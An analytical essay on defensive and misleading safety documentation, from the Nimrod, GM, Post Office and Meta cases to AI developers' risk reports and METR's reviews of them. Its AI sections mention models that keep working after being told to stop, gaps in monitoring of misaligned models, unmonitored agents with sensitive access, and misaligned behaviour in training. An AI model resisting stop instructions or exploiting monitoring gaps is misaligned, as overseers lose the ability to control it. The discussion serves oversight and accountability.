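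The false statements are even harder to explain by fear of blame. An engineer who knows that a compartment has no fire suppression gains little by writing that it does, since anybody who opens it can disprove the claim. One would expect such errors from people who thought they already knew the answer. The Review found that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a record of what they believed. They would probably have written most of it the same way even if nobody could have blamed them for an accident.

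The Ministry's Defence Logistics Organisation was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and the Review describes how financial targets displaced airworthiness as a priority. Aerossurance quotes a former senior officer who told the Review that by 2004 anyone who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of the budget, whereas earlier they had to be on top of airworthiness. The career risk the officer described came from overspending, not from being blamed for a crash.

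Haddon-Cave listed similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and add a "thud factor", and the conclusions tended to be the ones the customer or designer wanted. He also drew on Tim Kelly's description of the "apologetic safety case", which avoids uncomfortable truths so that the developer doesn't have to redesign the product. It may look exactly like a defensive safety case, but its writer fears the cost of a redesign.

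Lord Cullen had already heard of similar faults in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

In a reply published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE apologized "unreservedly" for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. This admitted less than the Review had found, which was that BAE had misled its customer. BAE also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That claim had some basis, since the presence of enemy forces cut short the investigation of the crash scene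 and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but BAE also had an obvious interest in making it.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming safety. He also wanted the services to write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. These changes should help against complacency and padding. They would do less to stop a contractor from hiding unfinished work, although a contractor could not mislead the services through a document they wrote themselves.

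### General Motors and the switch that wasn't a safety problem

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering, and in some crashes the airbags did not inflate. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.2 million in the United States. At the time, the company acknowledged at least 13 deaths. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) gives a later figure of 124 deaths and 275 injuries linked to the switches.

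GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. The resulting *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) is marked privileged and confidential on its cover page.

GM's engineers had known for years that the cars stalled. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that engineers, safety investigators and lawyers filed the stalls as a matter of "customer satisfaction" for 11 years. In the pump example, an engineer files the keypad fault under "user training" to keep it from looking like a hazard. Valukas gives a different explanation for GM. In a passage quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), he wrote that staff generally thought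 a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road.

They said so at the time and repeated it to his investigators. That is consistent with a sincere mistake, though they could also have told investigators this to protect themselves. The misclassification did more damage than any choice of words, because as long as nobody treated stalling as dangerous, the airbags' failure to inflate seemed to be a separate problem.

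Some General Motors employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The article also says GM kept many discussions secret because of their legal ramifications. Valukas's team never found an order against taking notes, and he compared the belief to an urban myth that employees passed on to each other. The lawyers may therefore have changed the record without giving any instruction, in which case a reform that only banned such instructions would have changed nothing.

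Without notes, it was also hard to say who had decided what. The switch went through "an astonishing number of committees", Valukas wrote, but he found the identity of any decision-maker "impenetrable". Employees described a "GM salute", which was crossing one's arms and pointing at other people, and a "GM nod", which was agreeing to a plan and then doing nothing about it. In the delegation experiment described earlier, people punished whoever had visibly made the choice, but at GM it was often unclear who that was.

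Insurance Journal (2014) reports that GM's lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages. This counts against the idea that fear of lawsuits governed the company. If GM's priority had been managing its legal risk, the warnings should have led to a faster recall, since every further crash made its position worse. Some employees worried about what they wrote, while the company neglected the larger legal danger posed by the defect. ACC Docket, a journal for corporate lawyers, questions whether the criticism of GM's lawyers was fair. The charges include failing to spot the trend in the lawsuits and interpreting their role too narrowly, neither of which amounts to suppressing evidence.

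### "Judgment words"

GM's training slides are much clearer evidence of defensive writing. On 31 January 2008, engineers who worked on car interiors attended a session on recalls that ended with advice on documentation. The slides became public in May 2014 as an exhibit to the *Consent Order* (2014), an agreement between GM and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

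The presenters told engineers to ask themselves how they would react if a newspaper or television station reported their words. They showed press cuttings about recalls and quoted a DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against that company at trial. They then listed "judgment words" to avoid. The Hill's *GM to staff* counts 69 words and phrases, from "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque" to "defect", "dangerous", "serious" and "safety". A further slide offered replacements, including these:

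| Instead of | Use |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defective | Does not perform to design |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |

The last replacement is an improvement, because another engineer learns more from the length of a crack than from the word "failed". Engineers can also report a fault without the phrase "rolling sarcophagus". The slides also included a sensible instruction for staff to follow up every risk they identified until somebody had dealt with it.

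Unlike the other words on the list, "defect" and "safety" have legal consequences. Under American law, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides that it relates to safety has five working days to tell the regulator. An engineer who writes that a switch "does not perform to design" has described the same fault without the word that would prompt someone to ask whether the five days had begun. The deadline doesn't appear in the slides, so it may not have been the reason for the list, but it made those two words the most harmful ones to discourage.

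The same session covered comments from staff who drove company cars. GM had reviewed ten weeks of comments filed under safety and judged 34% of them inappropriate. The presenters' example of a useful comment was that the windscreen wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. Their unhelpful examples included "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen", but also a driver's belief that the wheels were too weak and a report of something dangerous that had almost caused an accident. A safety investigator would want to know about a near miss, and asking the driver for more detail would have been more useful than asking for a calmer tone.

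The slides show that GM taught some of its engineers to write with an accuser in mind, but not that this delayed the recall. The engineers at the session worked on trim, and by then GM had been treating the stalls as a customer satisfaction problem for years. NHTSA (2014) nevertheless cited the slides as evidence of what was wrong with GM's corporate philosophy, and complained that the company had discouraged engineers from using words they need. It also described a GM team's meeting on 17 December 2013 that ended without agreement to report the switch, after which the team did not meet again until 31 January.

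In the order, GM admitted that it had notified the regulator late and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty. It also agreed to train staff to discuss defects openly and to disavow statements like those on the slides. GM could no longer use the lack of an exact cause or a remedy as a reason to delay a meeting about a recall. Most of the order lasted three years, but these commitments had no end date.

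The regulator had its own reasons to stress GM's secrecy. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the regulator had looked at data on Cobalt airbags in 2007 and 2010, and both times decided it lacked the data to open a formal investigation. Those decisions were easier to excuse if GM had withheld what it knew. That motive doesn't make the complaint wrong, and GM admitted the violation.

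### Minutes at the Post Office

In the third case, a lawyer recorded the motive for shaping documents at the time. Between 1999 and 2015, the UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches for theft, fraud or false accounting, relying on figures from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. In July 2013, after outside investigators had confirmed some of these faults, Simon Clarke, a barrister at the firm that handled many of the prosecutions, advised that a Fujitsu expert witness had failed to tell the courts about faults he knew of.

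The Post Office then began to hold a weekly conference call so that everyone who knew of a problem with Horizon could report it in one place. On 2 August 2013 Clarke wrote a second advice because he had heard that, after someone typed and emailed the minutes of an earlier call, an instruction followed to destroy them. The word he heard was "shredded". He had also heard that some people at the Post Office didn't want to minute the calls at all, because they thought nobody would have to disclose information that wasn't written down.

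Clarke told his client that this theory was wrong in criminal law. A prosecutor has a duty to record and keep relevant material as well as disclose it, and deciding not to keep a record to avoid disclosure could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. Clarke was relaying what others had told him, so his note doesn't establish who gave the instruction or how much, if anything, was destroyed. But it is unusually good evidence of motive, because it gives the reason for the thin minutes and was written the same summer.

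The episode is also evidence that legal duties can protect a record. Fear of disclosure made people want fewer minutes, but the rules on disclosure gave Clarke grounds to insist on keeping them. The two responses differed because some people understood the law better than others. Clarke's advice did little for those already convicted, who learned of it only during their appeals, more than seven years later. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in Hamilton v Post Office, and held that the failures of investigation and disclosure had made those prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court.

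A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It dealt mainly with compensation and the harm to branch managers and their families, including at least 13 suicides that may have been connected to the scandal. Williams also found that some senior people at the Post Office had known, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office continued to maintain that its data was always accurate. He left individual responsibility to a later volume.

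Self-protection explains the instruction about the minutes better than it explains the whole scandal. Many Post Office staff seem to have sincerely believed that Horizon was reliable and that the branch managers were thieves, much as the Nimrod's engineers believed that the aircraft was safe. But by August 2013 the people on the calls were discussing Horizon's faults every week, so ignorance does not explain why somebody wanted the minutes gone.

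### Research at Meta

The record on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is more recent and more disputed. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported allegations from current and former staff that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on the safety of children in virtual reality. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, repeated the main claims to a US Senate subcommittee.

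In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave journalists and Congress internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. According to the allegations, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects about six weeks later, suggesting that researchers either involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would cover their communications, or describe findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant". The second suggestion resembles GM's list of words. If the allegations are accurate, Meta's researchers changed how they wrote after the company's exposure to blame suddenly grew. Most inquiries lack this kind of before-and-after comparison.

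Meta replied that its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, in its headset division. These approvals show that Meta did not stop such research, but not what the researchers were allowed to ask or how they could report the answers.

The motive for deleting a record can be hard to establish. Sattizahn said that a manager had ordered him to delete the recording of an interview in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother on a Meta platform. Meta pointed out that privacy laws require companies to delete data about children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's consent. The deletion is consistent with both accounts. The written findings could help distinguish them, because a company concerned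 only with the child's privacy could delete the recording and still report, without names, what the family had said.

The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to young users. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of its Superior Court ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain communications about research on teenagers. Privilege doesn't cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud, and she found enough evidence that this exception applied. Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "button up" parts of their findings to limit the company's liability. Meta called these discussions routine and appropriate, and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

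Earlier cases on accident reports had seemed to let companies protect documents by sending them through lawyers. The ruling weakens that protection, because a company may lose privilege if its lawyers use their position to change what its research says. However, the judge was deciding who could see the documents, which requires less proof than a finding that Meta deceived the public.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their services since childhood, and awarded her a total of $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. The verdicts strengthen the case that Meta's products hurt children and that the company said too little about the harm. They don't show how far Meta's lawyers were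 responsible for what its researchers wrote. The settlements show even less, because companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

### What hindsight adds

All four records exist because something went badly wrong. Nobody has published the writing advice of a carmaker that never had a scandal, so we cannot tell whether GM's list was unusual. Haddon-Cave thought that many military safety cases had the same faults as the Nimrod's, yet most of the aircraft they covered had no similar accident. To learn how much a bad document adds to the risk, investigators would also have to read the documents of aircraft that did not crash.

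Investigators also know which hazard to look for. H73 now stands out in the Nimrod's hazard log, but in 2004 it was one of many unfinished entries. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the Ministry's project team, told the inquest that the aircraft would not have passed as safe to fly if the team had known then what it knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. He also accepted that the team had made a mistake in the hazard assessment. The two statements are compatible, because correcting the false statement about fire suppression didn't require hindsight, but recognizing H73 as the most important entry may have.

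People who examine the same events can disagree about motive. The coroner at the Nimrod inquest accused the Ministry of Defence of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave, who reviewed much the same history, rejected this as unjustified and blamed structure, culture and procedure, "not indifference". They also disagreed about the likely source of the fuel. Engineers could help to settle that question with physical evidence, but there is no comparable test for whether an organisation was indifferent.

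The investigators' position can also affect the result. The bacteriologist Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave's review had no statutory powers, sat in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of the Ministry's staff. Pennington thinks that its conclusions, which named the people at fault, leave no doubt about its independence. Valukas's independence is harder to judge, because he was chairman of Jenner & Block, a law firm that GM already used, and was reporting to the company's board.

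Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* accuses Valukas of "damage control". The campaign group says he ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to the regulator, and interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker of two switch designs. The group had been fighting GM for years and wanted a harsher verdict, but its objection is specific enough to check. An inquiry that starts with events after the design decision will naturally find more fault with communication than with engineering.

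For these reasons, documents that state a motive before anyone knew the outcome, such as Clarke's advice and GM's slides, deserve the most weight. Explanations that staff give an investigator years later are less reliable, because the staff now have something to lose. A motive inferred from a missing entry is the weakest evidence. By that standard, the record supports a finding of deliberate defensiveness at the Post Office in 2013 and in GM's training. The allegations about Meta are serious and partly documented. For most of the Nimrod safety case, the belief that the aircraft was safe is a better explanation than deliberate defensiveness.

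### A duty of candour

Inquiries have repeatedly urged Parliament to require officials to tell the truth about failures without being asked. The main campaign for such a duty of candour grew out of the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a crush at a Sheffield football ground that led to the deaths of 97 people. In 2012 an independent panel found that the police had substantially amended 164 of their officers' statements, and had removed or altered comments unfavourable to the force in 116 of them. The panel could compare the two versions because the originals survived. In a 2017 report to the government on the families' experiences, Bishop James Jones, who had chaired the panel, recommended a duty of candour for police officers.

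Since 2014, health care providers in England have had to tell patients or their families when care has caused significant harm. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill that would create a much broader duty, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which campaigners call the Hillsborough Law. Public authorities and officials would have to be candid with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, and volunteer relevant information. Those who deliberately or recklessly failed to do so could go to prison for up to two years. The bill would also make it an offence for officials to seriously mislead the public, and would give bereaved families legal aid at inquests where a public body is represented.

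The bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons in November 2025. In January 2026 ministers postponed its remaining stages there after a dispute over the intelligence services. The government had proposed to let the heads of those services control what their officers disclosed, and families objected that this would let an agency decide whether to expose its own failures.

In the earlier worked example, an author stays silent because investigators seldom find out what the author knew. A duty of candour should make discovery more likely, since any colleague who also knew would risk prison by keeping quiet. The duty would have mattered most at the Post Office, which is publicly owned, and would not have applied to GM or Meta. But the bill mainly concerns what officials tell an investigation, and by then the hazard has usually caused harm. Officials who expect to hand over every note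 may also take fewer notes. Clarke could object to the missing minutes in 2013 because prosecutors already had a duty to make a record as well as to disclose it.

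## Safety reports of AI developers

The Hillsborough Law would mostly apply once an investigation has begun, whereas laws on the most powerful AI models regulate what their developers may say about a danger before anyone is hurt. These laws are new, so there is little evidence of their effects, but outside reviewers have compared some of the developers' published documents with fuller private versions.

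Leading developers publish three main kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out a company's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report, the newest kind, uses evidence about several models to argue that they pose little danger.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) in October 2025. The report put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

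Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organized much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) makes eight numbered claims and breaks several of them into smaller ones. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered the possible threats thoroughly enough. The insulin pump's safety case depended on a similar claim without stating it.

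### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies choose most of the promises in their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if they break one. New York's RAISE Act is similar, especially since lawmakers amended it in 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

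| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| False statements | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Largely follows California | Allows fines for giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
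| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other laws | Largely follows California | The public may get a summary without sensitive details, while the regulator gets the full framework |
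| Good faith | Exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances | Largely follows California | No general exemption, but a fine requires intent or negligence |

California's ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a company could break it with a true statement that omits something important. The good-faith exception protects an honest mistake only if it was reasonable. The false statement about the Nimrod's fire suppression would probably fail that test.

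A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. Accident investigators would then have both the redacted and the full version of a safety document written before the accident, which is rare.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims by authors and publishers, 1,500 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Company lawyers therefore have much more to fear from private lawsuits than from SB 53.

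The state laws may not last. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would have overridden a great deal of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

### A warning is also evidence

A system card might warn that a model sometimes continues a task after the user tells it to stop. A hospital that reads the warning can decide not to use the model for drug orders. If the model later harms a patient elsewhere, the patient's lawyer can cite the same warning to a jury as evidence that the developer foresaw the danger.

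VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, argue that AI companies are unusually exposed to this problem because no other industry has documented its own foreseeable risks so publicly. They note that punitive damages depend on whether a company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. They conclude that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", and expect companies' top lawyers to push hard for less of it.

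This is a forecast, and the column names no lawyer who has asked for a weaker warning and no document that became vaguer as a result. It also gives the likely reply from company lawyers, that the developers spoke often about the dangers and worked hard to protect users. Viscusi's experiment partly supports that reply, because his mock jurors were most lenient towards a company that explained how its risk analyses had led to safer cars. But a developer that warned of a danger and then did nothing about it would look more like the companies those jurors punished.

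Developers may also gain less than a carmaker would from staying silent about a danger. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine how an AI system operates to work out what the people behind it did wrong. Courts would treat the system's ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care its developer took. No court has to adopt this proposal, but if one did, a developer that left a danger out of its system card could still face evidence of it from the system itself. Ordinary jurors may be less predictable, since some in the study by Nguyen and colleagues moved blame from an AI system to its victim or user.

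Claims that a product is safe also carry legal risk. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over its claims about safety. The states have yet to prove their allegations, but such suits push companies in the opposite direction from the one VandeHei and Allen expect. A lawyer who deletes a warning to avoid one lawsuit may leave an unqualified claim of safety that exposes the client to another.

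Developers that sell shares to the public have another reason to be candid about risks. Anthropic has filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator for a public share sale, and a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus can be liable to the people who buy its shares. It would be awkward for the company to warn investors about a danger but not its users.

### What METR saw in the private report

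The best evidence about omissions comes from METR, whose staff have read both the public and the private versions of Anthropic's reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much worse, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

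The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, which is another case of probative blindness. Anthropic's conclusion may still be correct, but the reviewers reached it partly through different reasoning.

The private version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though the conclusion about overall risk did not change. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

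Anthropic had a good reason to withhold at least some of this material. It acknowledges in its public report that the monitoring has gaps, and explains that it left out specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A model with access to this information might be harder to monitor. Full disclosure here would probably leave the public worse off, but Anthropic could have given readers a more accurate idea of how well the monitoring worked without describing any weakness.

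A second comparison concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), reports that the public version in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

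The public sentence wasn't false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out important uncertainty. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

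Anthropic may have left out this qualification to avoid appearing to have crossed a line, or may have lost it while shortening a complicated estimate for a general audience. Someone would have to see the drafts and the comments on them to tell which. Trade secrecy doesn't explain the omission well, because a competitor learns very little from the admission that a figure just under two might be just over it, and the private wording has since become public.

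Other reviews have been more favourable. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly in a report on sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR's staff had seen the unredacted text. Later in the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

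Anthropic's August report also contains admissions that would be useful to a plaintiff and that a company concerned only with protecting itself would have cut. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's discussion of it, has section headings about direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These admissions don't prove that Anthropic disclosed everything, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that its lawyers remove whatever might look bad in court.

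### Publishing without approval

Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or blocked it entirely, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions. The published review shows that Anthropic tolerated criticism in this case, but not how often a company with such a veto would use it, because the public can't read a blocked review.

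The terms have since changed. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access comparable to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The French technology journalist Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that six evaluators had moved in and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The critical October review came out five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to write it under the older terms.

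Anthropic can still demand redactions, a power that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes as authority over certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious users and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

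The first big assessment with this kind of access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how far redaction can go. It estimates how much faster Anthropic had become at improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

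METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

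That right matters because readers can at least see where evidence is missing. METR, a competent reader, has also examined the evidence, whereas no competent reader examined the Nimrod's hazard log. But the public has to trust METR's judgment. If METR misjudged an ambiguous chart that Anthropic has redacted, no outside researcher can correct the mistake.

Some critics don't think METR is independent enough to be trusted in this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges thinks that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

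The objection about access is stronger. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. In its two autumn reviews, it criticized the company on points that Anthropic would surely have preferred to win, so its staff can evidently disagree with Anthropic. But Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its government supervisor. METR could then tell the public, which would embarrass Anthropic, but it would no longer know what was happening inside the company.

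### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson should know whether lawyers weaken safety reports. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit.

The Reuters account in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), reports that Robinson blamed a fast-paced culture. OpenAI tends to release a system and strengthen the safeguards when problems appear, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson thinks this no longer works for advanced AI and wants safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that his former colleagues are smart and try to make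 good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

None of the press accounts of the essay mentions lawyers or legal review. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson doesn't think more regulations and laws would be enough. The absence of legal interference from these accounts is mild evidence that it wasn't his main concern, because he was in a good position to notice it and had already decided to criticize the company in public. The evidence is only mild because newspaper summaries leave things out and a former employee may have confidentiality duties.

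OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". A spokesperson said the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and is tightening the security of its research and testing systems. In the week that Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model after it failed the company's own safety tests, which partly supports this reply. A company that tests only for show would not have cancelled the launch over the results. Robinson could answer that OpenAI should have had those safeguards in place before it trained the model.

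Haste can produce the same gaps as fear of blame. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with earlier disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They warn about constant rushing, symbolic compliance and, citing Power, staff who carry out risk management as an end in itself. They argue mostly by analogy and don't measure how common these habits are at AI companies. Robinson's account fits the warning about rushing better than the one about symbolic compliance, because he describes people who wanted to do the work well but had too little time.

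### Do promises weaken when breaking them carries a penalty?

SB 53 lets a developer write its own framework and fines the developer for not following it, which gives developers an obvious reason to promise less. If they do so, their frameworks should become looser after the penalties take effect, mainly in the documents the penalties cover.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. It tracked four kinds of risk, including the model's power to persuade people. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the list and added that OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. It also promised to announce any relaxation publicly,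 after confirming that the risks had changed, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The timing counts against the prediction. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, five months after OpenAI loosened its framework. EU lawmakers had agreed on fines before OpenAI's change, but the fines would not take effect until more than a year after it. Competition is a simpler explanation for the change, and it is the reason given in the clause.

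In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety measures. The third version, from February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally in that situation. It separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as non-binding.

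Anthropic's reasons were that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It also argued that stopping while less careful developers continued could leave the world less safe. These reasons are plausible, but they all also favoured continuing development.

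This version appeared less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so the timing fits the prediction. But Anthropic had already published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy the law, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that might go beyond the law's requirements. California's penalty for not following a framework would therefore apply mainly to the compliance document, so Anthropic had less legal reason to weaken the voluntary policy. A misleading statement about either document could still be unlawful.

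The fact that Anthropic has two documents is better evidence for the prediction than the change to either one. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, calls the compliance framework a weaker supplement and complains that it has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defended both the framework and the changes to the older policy as necessary for flexibility, which in effect concedes that a company wants more flexibility in a promise the state can enforce. This doesn't show that the law made anyone less safe, because the voluntary policy still exists and the enforceable one is new.

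In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company could reduce its legal risk from such accusations by writing more clearly or by promising less.

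The law at least makes the changes easier to follow. A developer that materially changes its framework under SB 53 must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic also lists changes to its voluntary policy in the August risk report, including new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, and revised redaction rules. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and both loosened some promises for reasons that had little to do with fines. A better test would track every developer the law covers and compare them with similar developers just below the size limit.

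### Other reasons for omissions

In the insulin pump example, a company protecting a secret could still include it in a regulator's confidential copy, but a company that feared a lawsuit would leave the information out of any copy a court could obtain. Anthropic wrote down the examples of weak monitoring and the possibility that its speed-up exceeded two, and gave both to METR. On this test, security and trade secrets explain its redactions better than fear of litigation does, although concern for its public image could still have influenced which version the public saw. In the allegations about Meta's research on children, by contrast, lawyers' advice reportedly affected what researchers wrote in the first place.

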